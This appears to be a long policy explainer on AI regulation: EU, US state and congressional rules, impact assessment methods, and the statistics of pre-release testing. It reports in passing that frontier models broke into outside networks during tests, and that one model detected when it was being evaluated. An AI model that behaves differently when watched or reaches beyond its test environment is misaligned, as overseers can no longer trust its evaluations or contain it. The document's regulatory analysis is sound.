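The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter because much of what it needs to know happens inside the companies.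 According to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI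 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Any investigation will have to settle whether the Act covers what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 2(8) likewise exempts research and testing before sale. Several lawyers have therefore concluded that the Act does not cover incidents during testing.

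The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so it gives little protection to a company that was testing a model it already sold. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition. The companies' defence is therefore much stronger for an unreleased model than for one that customers were already using. If that defence succeeds, the Act will do little to regulate the most dangerous period of testing.

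### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws mainly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law.

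New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, as The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act*. The table compares both laws with the EU's rules.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
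| What they must publish | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
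| Control over release | No prior approval, but the Commission can request restriction or withdrawal | No prior approval | No prior approval |

Reporting deadlines and fines differ widely between jurisdictions. If a developer discovered on a Monday that its model had broken into a company's network, it might have to inform New York by Thursday and the EU's AI Office by Saturday, but it could wait another week to inform California unless someone was in immediate danger. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be about $300 million in the EU but only $1 million for a single violation in California, so California's law depends heavily on the developer's concern for its reputation.

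Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's and New York's laws, but it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, which the public can rarely learn from a published framework. But because the audits are annual, a developer could release several models between audits. None of the three states makes release conditional on official approval.

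### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

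Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go beyond a duty to assess risk and require developers to get approval, in effect a licence, before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time the models it was written for would probably be out of date.

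### How far can outsiders trust the assessments?

All these laws rely on the developer's account of its own models, and outsiders have found that account incomplete. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

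The episode supports outside review, because METR could hardly have made the correction from published material. It also shows how much a reviewer depends on the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That concern may be justified, but readers cannot check it.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold covers both expected and observed progress, so the company was following its policy. But Anthropic had written the threshold, interpreted it and chosen when to announce that it had been met, and by then METR, the outside reviewer, had already measured a doubling.

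The tests are less reliable than a list of scores suggests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), records more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. In the incidents of the summer, developers did not notice that their tests had a live internet connection. They may also have misjudged other features of those tests, including some that made a model look safer than it was.

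### Who should set the bar?

Under the Code and the state laws, developers largely write the standards they must meet. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties rest on "providers' self-declarations" and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. This arrangement can also discourage developers from promising many difficult tests, because failing to carry out any of them would break California's law, whereas a few vague promises carry little risk. Publishing the frameworks lets journalists and competitors compare them, but embarrassment is a weak deterrent for a company that expects to gain a lot from an early release.

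Supporters of self-written frameworks reply that a legislature could not keep fixed tests up to date. The computing threshold supports their argument. Legislators chose a number that covered a handful of models, and within about a year of the Act's entry into force, the Code's drafters were warning that it would soon cover hundreds. A detailed test of hacking ability would probably become outdated sooner, and developers could train their models to pass it. Developers also know more about their models than any official does, so requiring them to look for unexpected dangers can reveal some that a standard test would miss.

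This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute, but not against letting a regulator set them. China's standard requires providers to update their test questions every month, and a regulator could also regularly update tests of dangerous abilities. The EU has already taken some steps in this direction. The Code specifies four risks a developer must examine, requires measurable tiers and brings in outside evaluators, without specifying any tests. But it sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be before the developer has to stop, just as there is no common limit on the residual risk of hiring software.

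The Commission could narrow this gap without new legislation. It will receive the frameworks of every company that signs the Code, so it can identify those with unusually lax tiers, ask them for a justification and, if the answer is poor, run its own evaluation of the model. It is doubtful that a few dozen evaluators can do this well.

### Should governments approve models before release?

Advocates of prior approval point out that some releases are irreversible. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recover one that thousands of people have downloaded. They also argue that a developer under commercial pressure is a poor judge of its own product, which is why regulators approve new medicines and aircraft before the public uses them.

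Outside checks have some expert support. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 62 and 87 per cent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 98 per cent thought such audits technically feasible. But these are opinions about a measure that hardly anyone had tried at the time. The question also concerned only independent audits, and an expert who favoured those could still oppose giving a government agency a veto.

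There are serious practical objections to requiring official approval. Medicines regulators can rely on clinical trials with established methods, but evaluators of AI models still disagree about what their results mean. Approval based on a doubtful test could reassure the public more than it should. Approval also takes skilled staff, whom governments struggle to recruit, and the British incident shows that a capable public institute can make the same kind of mistake as a company. Delaying the release of a model that finds software flaws could also keep defenders from using it to repair them.

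Approval at release would also come too late for some dangers. The models that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, so a rule that applies only once a company seeks permission to release would not have stopped them. Schiff's proposal has this weakness if it adds only an approval requirement. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have a better chance of noticing a faulty test set-up, although they could become too close to the people they supervise.

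The case for requiring approval is strongest for models that anyone can download, because a mistaken release can't be reversed. For models that stay on a company's servers, a regulator could get much of the benefit if it received the full risk report several weeks before release and had the power to object. The EU already has most of the necessary powers, but the Code lets companies submit the evidence on the day of release or later.

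## How is an impact assessment carried out?

An impact assessment starts with one planned use of an AI system and the people it would affect, unlike safety tests on the most capable models, which start with what a model can do in any setting. The assessors describe the system and the harm it could do, decide what to change, and judge whether to go ahead at all. Europe has two main methods. HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe, is detailed but voluntary. The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act is much shorter, but it will be mandatory for certain deployers from 2 December 2027.

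Suppose a city in the EU pays benefits to 40,000 households, and its investigators can check 1,000 claims a year for fraud. The city plans to buy software that scores every claim using the household's bank records, address and past claims, and selects the 1,000 with the highest scores. The city would suspend payments to those households during the investigation, which usually takes eight weeks.

### HUDERIA's status and structure

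The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA on 28 November 2024, building on a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), it has no legal effect and is not an aid to interpreting the organisation's AI treaty. HUDERIA has four elements, followed by regular review:

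1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA):** find the risks and decide how much further work they justify.
2. **Stakeholder engagement:** learn from the people the system could affect.
3. **Risk and impact assessment:** examine each harm in detail.
4. **Mitigation plan:** decide how to prevent or repair the harm.

Users may change the order or leave parts out. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025) explains that the committee at first adopted only the main text and postponed the practical tools. The COBRA resources, which list risk factors and rights, followed a year later. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the Committee of Ministers approved them on 25 February 2026, but the Council of Europe's formal record is that the ministers' deputies "took note of" them.

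The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Méthodologie et modèle* (2026), the French edition of the full text, states that the resources are neither examples of good practice nor minimum standards. It has no similar tools for the other three elements, so assessors get a lot of help with finding risks but much less with consulting people or deciding what is acceptable.

### Scoping and risk factors

The team starts by recording the system's purpose and data, how much control people have over it, whom it could affect and who is responsible for each part. The methodology recommends a mix of technical and non-technical experts. The city might choose a data analyst, a benefits lawyer, an investigator and a housing officer who knows what happens to tenants who pay their rent late.

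The team then looks for risk factors, which are features of the system or its setting that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. The COBRA resources group them by where the system will operate (A), how the developer built it (B) and how the user will run it (C). The table has shortened versions of six of the questions, with answers the city might give.

| COBRA question | What the city might find |
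|---|---|
| A.4.1: Do the data reflect past unfair treatment? | Investigators used to concentrate on districts with many immigrants, so they found more fraud there |
| A.4.2: Could the system affect vulnerable people disproportionately? | Most claimants have no savings to live on if payments stop |
| B.1.1: Could another approach meet the need with less harm? | Comparing claims with wage records might reveal much of the undeclared income |
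| B.6.5: Do the performance measures go beyond accuracy? | The supplier reports only that the software is 97 per cent accurate |
| C.5.1: Do people really control the system? | Investigators cannot see why a claim scored highly |
| C.7.1: How strongly does the system influence decisions? | A high score is enough to suspend a payment |

The question about accuracy matters because fraud is rare. Suppose that 800 of the 40,000 claims are fraudulent, and that 250 of the 1,000 claims the software selects are among them. The software is right about those 250 claims and about the 38,450 honest claims it leaves alone:

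Accuracy = (250 + 38,450) / 40,000 = 96.75 per cent

Three-quarters of the households that the city's software selects have done nothing wrong. Software that never selected anyone would be 98 per cent accurate, because only about 2 per cent of households commit fraud. The city's software is still useful for finding fraud, because 1,000 checks of households it selects would uncover about 250 cases, compared with about 20 from 1,000 random checks.

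### Mapping the harms

The next step is to identify the rights the system could affect. The COBRA resources list 17 areas of concern and suggest which ones matter in each sector. For family life and social protection, they suggest seven, including privacy, equality, property and children. The entry on health and social protection mentions AI that detects wrongly paid benefits. It warns that errors can have serious consequences and often affect vulnerable people.

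The suggestions for this sector leave out justice and the rule of law, even though a claimant whom the city suspects of fraud needs a fair chance to respond. The list is only illustrative, but a team that treated it as complete could overlook the right to contest an accusation.

For each harm, the team makes a first estimate of severity and probability. Severity has three parts in HUDERIA:

- **Scale:** how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it.
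- **Scope:** how many people suffer it, and for how long.
- **Reversibility:** how far those people can return to their earlier situation, and how much effort that takes.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest household loses eight weeks of benefits | Serious | About 750 households a year | Partial: back payments do not undo the hardship | Almost certain |
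| A household loses its home after a suspension | Very serious | A few households | Poor | Possible |
| The city examines the bank records of people it has no reason to suspect | Moderate | Nearly all 40,000 households | Partial: the city can delete the data but not undo the intrusion | Certain |

The methodology also calls for assessors to consider exposure, the share of a group that a harm affects. Suppose that 10,000 of the claimants are foreign-born and that fraud is equally common among them and everyone else. If half of the 750 honest claimants the software selects are foreign-born, it wrongly selects 375 of the 9,800 honest foreign-born claimants, or 3.8 per cent, but only 375 of the 29,400 other honest claimants, or 1.3 per cent. An honest foreign-born claimant is then three times as likely to face an investigation, a difference the accuracy figure does not show.

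HUDERIA leaves open how to combine severity with probability. A team may use calculations, a matrix, written rules or plain judgement. The city might use this matrix:

| | Unlikely | Possible | Likely or certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low severity** | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| **Medium severity** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| **High severity** | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

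Losing a home is so severe that it is a high risk even though it is only possible. The bank checks are also a high risk if the team rates their severity as medium, but a medium risk if the team rates it as low. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the team's judgement of severity, which the matrix does not determine.

### Triage and the decision to stop

In triage, a team decides how much more assessment a system needs. It can stop early if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, as with software that assigns meeting rooms, or if the team concludes that nobody should build or use the system.

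HUDERIA supports that decision with a set of "zero questions". They cover whether AI suits the problem, whether existing methods would work better, whether the data are good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, whether the organisation has the staff to control the risks, and how people could misuse the system.

Suppose a pilot shows that comparing claims with wage records would find 220 cases of fraud in 1,000 investigations. The software would find only 30 more, but it would examine everyone's bank records and treat foreign-born claimants much worse. The city would then have good reason to abandon the purchase before spending money on the later stages.

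Under the methodology, teams should consider the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to what already happens. If investigators currently rely on hunches and select honest foreign-born claimants at five times the rate of others, software that selects them at three times the rate would reduce the unfairness. That counts in the software's favour, but it doesn't make the remaining gap lawful. The city should compare the software with the best practical alternative as well as with its current practice.

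### Engagement, full assessment and mitigation

If the city continues, it can consult the people the system would affect. HUDERIA sets out five steps: identify the groups, reflect on the team's background and blind spots, set objectives, choose a method and carry it out. The second step, which the methodology calls "positionality reflection", is useful here because officials with steady salaries may not realise that a cleaner's income changes every week, and that the software could mistake those changes for undeclared work.

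In the full assessment, the team uses what it has learned to work out how each harm would happen, then re-rates its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. It also considers effects that build up across systems. If the tax office uses similar software, the cleaner could face two investigations into the same irregular income.

The mitigation plan follows an order of preference:

| Option | What the city could do |
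|---|---|
| Avoid | Keep paying benefits until an investigator finds evidence of fraud |
| Mitigate | Remove addresses from the data, and let investigators close weak cases early |
| Restore | Repay missing benefits and delete the suspicion from the household's file |
| Compensate | Pay for overdraft fees and other losses |

Continuing payments would remove most of the risk of eviction without changing the software. The gap between foreign-born and other claimants is harder to close, because past claims and bank records may reveal much the same information as an address. The methodology lets the team return to the zero questions at this stage. If the gap remains after the city has tried to reduce it, the team should recommend against using the software.

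If the city decides to proceed, it should plan to repeat the assessment when the data, the law or the use of the system changes, for instance if another department wants to use the scores for childcare subsidies. HUDERIA calls for more frequent reviews where conditions change quickly, but does not set a fixed interval.

### Article 27: who must assess, and when

RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 27 of the AI Act as amended in 2026. The article requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to do a fundamental rights impact assessment when they deploy AI for any high-risk use the Act lists, except critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do one only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. For example, a bank would have to assess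 AI that scores its borrowers, but not AI that ranks job applicants.

The city is a public body, so the remaining issue is whether its software is high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city could argue that its software only chooses whom to investigate. This argument is weak while a high score stops payments, but it would be stronger if the city kept paying during investigations. Continued payments would protect claimants, but could also make it less certain that the Act covers the software, unless authorities read the category to include selecting people for fraud investigations.

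The city must complete the assessment before first using the software and update it when any of the required information changes. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. This saves work when many cities buy the same product, but a provider's assessment based on a city with few immigrants would be of little use in judging the risk of discrimination in a city with many.

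| What Article 27 requires | What the city might write | What HUDERIA adds |
|---|---|---|
| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | Scores select claims for investigation and suspend payments | A comparison with ways of finding fraud without AI |
| The period and frequency of use | Monthly scoring for three years | Effects that build up over time or across systems |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | All claimants and their families, with details on foreign-born claimants | Which groups would suffer most from the same error |
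| The specific risks of harm, in light of the provider's information | Hardship, eviction, discrimination and loss of privacy | Scale, scope and reversibility for each harm |
| Human oversight, following the instructions for use | An investigator reviews every selected claim | Whether the investigator has real control |
| Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Rapid repayment and a complaints officer | A preference for avoiding harm over repairing it |

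Article 27 does not expressly require the city to show that it needs the software or that the benefits justify the harm. The city could describe the threefold gap accurately, promise to handle complaints about it, and still complete every item. The article also does not specify a result that would require the city to stop.

After the assessment, the city must send the results and a completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The article does not require approval or a waiting period, so the most likely reason for the city to stop is discrimination law. Officials would find it hard to defend the software against a discrimination claim after recording the gap in writing, and their lawyers might advise them not to use it.

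### The overlap with data protection

The city must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, because it would use personal data to score people in a way that could cost them their income. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, examine the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures to address those risks. Data protection law therefore already requires much of what is missing from Article 27, at least for the use of personal data.

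The rights assessment and the data protection assessment can share material. Under the original Act, the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment where the data protection assessment already meets some of the same requirements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* shows. The Digital Omnibus instead lets the deployer refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment.

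Campaigners disagree about how worrying cross-referencing is. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that it could become a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a non-profit that works on civic freedoms, welcomes the change. ECNL had recommended cross-references and notes that deployers must still assess the effects on fundamental rights. During the negotiations, it had feared that data protection assessments would replace rights assessments.

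ECNL is right about the text, since a deployer may cross-reference the data protection assessment only where that assessment already meets an obligation in Article 27. If the city's data protection officer examined who can see the bank records but not what happens when a family's payments stop, the city must still assess the risk of eviction. EDRi's concern about practice is also reasonable, because a busy official may well assume that the existing document covers everything, and only an authority that reads both assessments would notice the gap.

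The AI Office must produce a template questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment that allows cross-references where relevant. It was still developing the template in mid-2026, according to *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a guide from the software vendor Aona AI. Until the template appears, deployers can use academic proposals such as *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), which sets out key elements for a model of the assessment. A template with separate questions on discrimination, loss of income and the right to complain would make careless cross-references easier to spot.

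### Can a right have a score?

The main objection to these methods is that rights are not quantities. A right is supposed to protect a person from being sacrificed for other people's benefit. If the city could offset the unfair selection of 375 foreign-born claimants against the money it recovers, large enough savings would justify any amount of discrimination.

HUDERIA is open to this criticism because its triage stage involves judging whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the same passage, the team separately considers whether the system is incompatible with respect for human rights, but the passage does not explain what to do if the system passes one test and fails the other.

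Scoring can also rate very different harms as equally severe. If the city rates scale, scope and difficulty of reversal from 1 to 4 and multiplies the ratings, eviction might score 4 × 1 × 4 = 16, because it is grave and hard to reverse but affects few people. Examining everyone's bank records might also score 16 (2 × 4 × 2).

Suppose the city keeps every judgement but relabels the four levels 1, 2, 4 and 8. Eviction then scores 8 × 1 × 8 = 64, and the bank checks score 2 × 8 × 2 = 32. Eviction now scores twice as high as the bank checks only because the labels changed. The levels show which harm is worse on each measure but not by how much, so multiplying them makes the result look more precise than the judgements are.

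Some lawyers would replace scoring with the proportionality test that courts already use when a government restricts a right. The city would have to pass each step in order:

1. **Legitimate aim:** preventing fraud qualifies.
2. **Suitability:** the software finds far more fraud than random checks, so it passes.
3. **Necessity:** comparing wage records finds almost as much fraud and intrudes less, so the city would struggle to show that it needs the software.
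4. **Balance:** even if the city needs the software to find the last 30 cases, it must show that they justify examining the bank records of 40,000 households.

This order prevents the city from relying on a large benefit when a less harmful method would do. Courts can also apply the test without numbers. In 2020, a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. The court accepted the system's aim but ruled that the legislation behind it did not fairly balance that aim against the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not adequately check how the system worked.

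Proportionality is a weaker check when officials apply it to their own project. A court hears from both sides, whereas the city might declare the software "necessary and proportionate" without further analysis. It could argue that wage records are not a real alternative because they find 30 fewer cases, and the test has no threshold for how large that difference must be. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, also allow no balancing against other interests.

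Supporters of structured scales can reply that ratings make such judgements visible. If the city rates eight weeks without benefits as "low severity", a claimant or auditor can challenge that claim. Ratings also help a team decide what to fix first, which a legal test does not. Gasiola and colleagues similarly suggest ranking harms by seriousness instead of pricing them.

The objection holds against adding up scores for different rights or subtracting benefits from them, but it is much weaker against rating each harm separately to decide which needs attention first. The city should use the proportionality and discrimination tests to decide whether it may use the software, and use the ratings only to plan its safeguards. HUDERIA allows this approach because it accepts rules in place of calculations, but it also allows a team to multiply all the scores together.

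### Are the people affected really consulted?

The city could comply with every rule described here without speaking to any claimants. HUDERIA treats engagement as optional and leaves the process to the authorities or the project team. Article 27 does not mention consultation, although the Act's preamble suggests deployers could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to seek people's views "where appropriate", but without compromising commercial or public interests or security.

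Consulting benefit claimants is also difficult because they depend on the city for their income and may not want to criticise it, especially about fraud. The people most at risk may have little time, speak another language or distrust officials. Welfare advice groups can speak for some of them and have often seen what happens when benefits are suspended by mistake, but they mainly know the people who sought help.

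Timing is a good test of whether a consultation is genuine. Before the city signs a contract, claimants could persuade it to keep paying benefits during investigations or to choose the wage-record check instead. After it signs, they may be able to change little more than the wording of the letters. HUDERIA's criteria include giving participants enough information to understand the system's implications and assigning follow-up to named people or bodies. A city that took these criteria seriously would record each objection and explain what it did in response.

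### Should the assessment be public?

Neither method requires the city to publish the whole assessment. HUDERIA recommends making findings and action plans public "where appropriate", and Article 27 only requires the city to notify the authority. But the Act as adopted in 2024 requires public authorities to register their use of most listed high-risk systems in the EU database and include summaries of both the rights assessment and the data protection assessment. ECNL complains that data protection assessments currently go unpublished, so even summaries would be an improvement. Canada requires its federal departments to publish their assessments.

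A summary can easily leave out the most important details. The city might report that it "identified and mitigated a risk of bias" without giving the selection rates for foreign-born and other claimants. With the full assessment, a journalist could recalculate the gap between those rates, a welfare group could point out a harm the team missed, and a rejected claimant's lawyer could check whether the city kept its promises.

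Officials can reasonably object that fraudsters would learn how to avoid selection, though this concern applies mainly to details such as the exact signals and score thresholds. Error rates, the alternatives that the city considered and the results of consultation would not help anyone hide undeclared income. Suppliers may also want to protect trade secrets, and a team may write less frankly if it expects its words to appear in court.

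Keeping the assessment frank is harder, because admitting a risk of discrimination can help people sue the city. But the authority already receives the results, and a court may be able to order the city to hand over the rest. The city should remove the signals and thresholds and publish the assessment before it starts using the software, while claimants still have a chance to change the decision.

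## What can testing before release establish?

Testing before release can establish roughly how often an AI system fails on cases like those in the test, but not how it will treat people unlike those in the test. Most tests also don't show whether using the system will leave anyone better off. A welfare model in Amsterdam and a widely used hospital model both did well in their developers' tests, then much worse on later cases.

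### From a legal word to a test

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but testers cannot measure either property directly. They must first choose a harm, a metric (the quantity to measure), a threshold, the cases to test and a rule for acting on the result. The firm that sells CV-ranking software to a bank might choose as follows.

| Choice | "Accurate" | "Robust" |
|---|---|---|
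| Harm | The tool overlooks a qualified applicant | The tool changes its mind because of a CV's layout |
| Metric | Share of qualified applicants left off the shortlist | Share of CVs whose result changes when the same text has a new layout |
| Threshold | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Test cases | Recent applicants to the bank, whom two recruiters rate without seeing the scores | The same CVs in five common layouts |
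| Decision rule | Release only if the whole margin of error is below the threshold | Above the threshold, fix the tool and test it on new CVs |

The decision rule can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the tool leaves out 9 per cent of 400 qualified applicants. That is below the limit, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be almost 12 per cent. The tool fails the rule in the table, but it would pass a rule based only on the measured rate.

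The firm should make all these choices before it sees any results. Otherwise, it can keep looking until something passes. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one, and the firm compares them on 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one apparent improvement is 64 per cent. Article 9 already requires providers to fix metrics and thresholds in advance.

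Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into 66 checks. They separate controls, which examine an organisation's procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. Their tests of robustness include extreme loads, deliberately introduced faults and attacks by people trying to break the system. They and the vehicle maker Scania are applying the scheme to an AI system that monitors a vehicle's internal network for cyberattacks.

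Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests. For fairness, an assessor verifies that the developer applied fairness metrics across protected groups, but the scheme does not specify a metric or a maximum gap. Buscemi and colleagues did not intend the scheme to be prescriptive, and one set of thresholds could hardly suit both a truck and a bank. But a developer could complete the whole list and still have to make the choices that determine whether its product passes.

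### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still consistent with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

For the 300 error-free rejections discussed earlier, this gives the upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 if the system fails once. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses would take three million cases without one, so ordinary testing cannot rule out very rare harms.

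The cases must also be independent. If the CV firm makes 3,000 test documents by rewording 30 real CVs, it will learn little more from them than from the original 30.

When failures do occur, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for a measured rate *r* is:

Margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

If a fraud model wrongly flags 10 per cent of 200 honest people in a subgroup, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6 and 14 per cent. Halving the margin would take 800 people. The margin is wider when comparing two groups. With 200 honest people in each, measured rates of 10 and 15 per cent could differ by chance alone, because the margin on the difference is about 6.5 points.

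Rare outcomes require even larger samples. If 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, a tester needs about 6,700 applications to get 200 fraudulent ones, and many more to check whether the model misses fraud equally often in every group. A developer that reports "no significant difference between groups" may have tested too few people to detect one.

### From the laboratory to a live pilot

A large sample does not help much if it comes from the wrong setting. Developers can test a system in four main settings, each closer to real use than the one before.

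| Kind of test | What happens | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | The developer runs the system on invented or selected cases, including attacks | Whether it fails under particular conditions | How often those conditions occur in real use |
| Test on past records | The system scores old cases with known outcomes | Error rates over many cases, quickly and cheaply | Mistakes in the records, and changes since then |
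| Silent trial | The system scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on the scores | Performance on current people and data | How staff would respond to the scores |
| Supervised pilot | Staff use the system on a limited number of real cases, and can stop | Effects on decisions and workload | Rare or slow harms |

Laboratory tests are the best way to try a system under dangerous or unusual conditions, but the most capable models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. Testing simpler models on past records avoids that problem, but it can miss faults that appear as soon as a model processes new data.

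*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a fault in a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery for a blockage. The researchers measured the model's performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images, set aside for testing. In a silent trial on new patients, it scored 0.50 and, at its chosen threshold, marked every kidney as obstructed.

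The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected hardly improved the model's performance. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the researchers converted the new images, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. The original test could not have revealed the problem, because all its images came from the same collection as the training images.

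The second trial also shows that a perfect score in a small subgroup can be weak evidence. The model found all six obstructed cases among girls, and Kwong and colleagues report a confidence interval with no width. Solving the earlier equation exactly for six cases gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on the miss rate, so the model could be missing more than a third of such cases in girls.

A silent trial is only as good as the outcomes it compares the model's outputs with. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such trials and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most trials reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians found at the point of care. The researcher leading a project to write guidance wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to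 Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

In welfare, even a careful silent trial does not by itself show how much fraud a model misses. A hospital usually learns which patients became ill, but a city rarely learns whether an applicant it never investigated had made a false claim. To estimate the missed fraud, the city would have to investigate a random sample of the people the model rated low-risk, most of whom would be honest.

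Even a good silent trial doesn't show that using the system helps anyone, because staff may ignore correct warnings or trust wrong ones. A randomised trial can show whether it helps by comparing outcomes with and without the system. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive and recommends silent trials that track an outcome closely related to the one that matters. These silent trials are a sensible way to decide which systems deserve a randomised trial, but they are a weak substitute for one.

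### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with plenty of data from the right setting, a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a fraud model scores two groups that differ in their base rate, the share of people who have committed fraud.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 50 | 100 |
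| Honest claims flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Share of fraud found | 50% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Share of honest people flagged | 5.6% | 12.5% |

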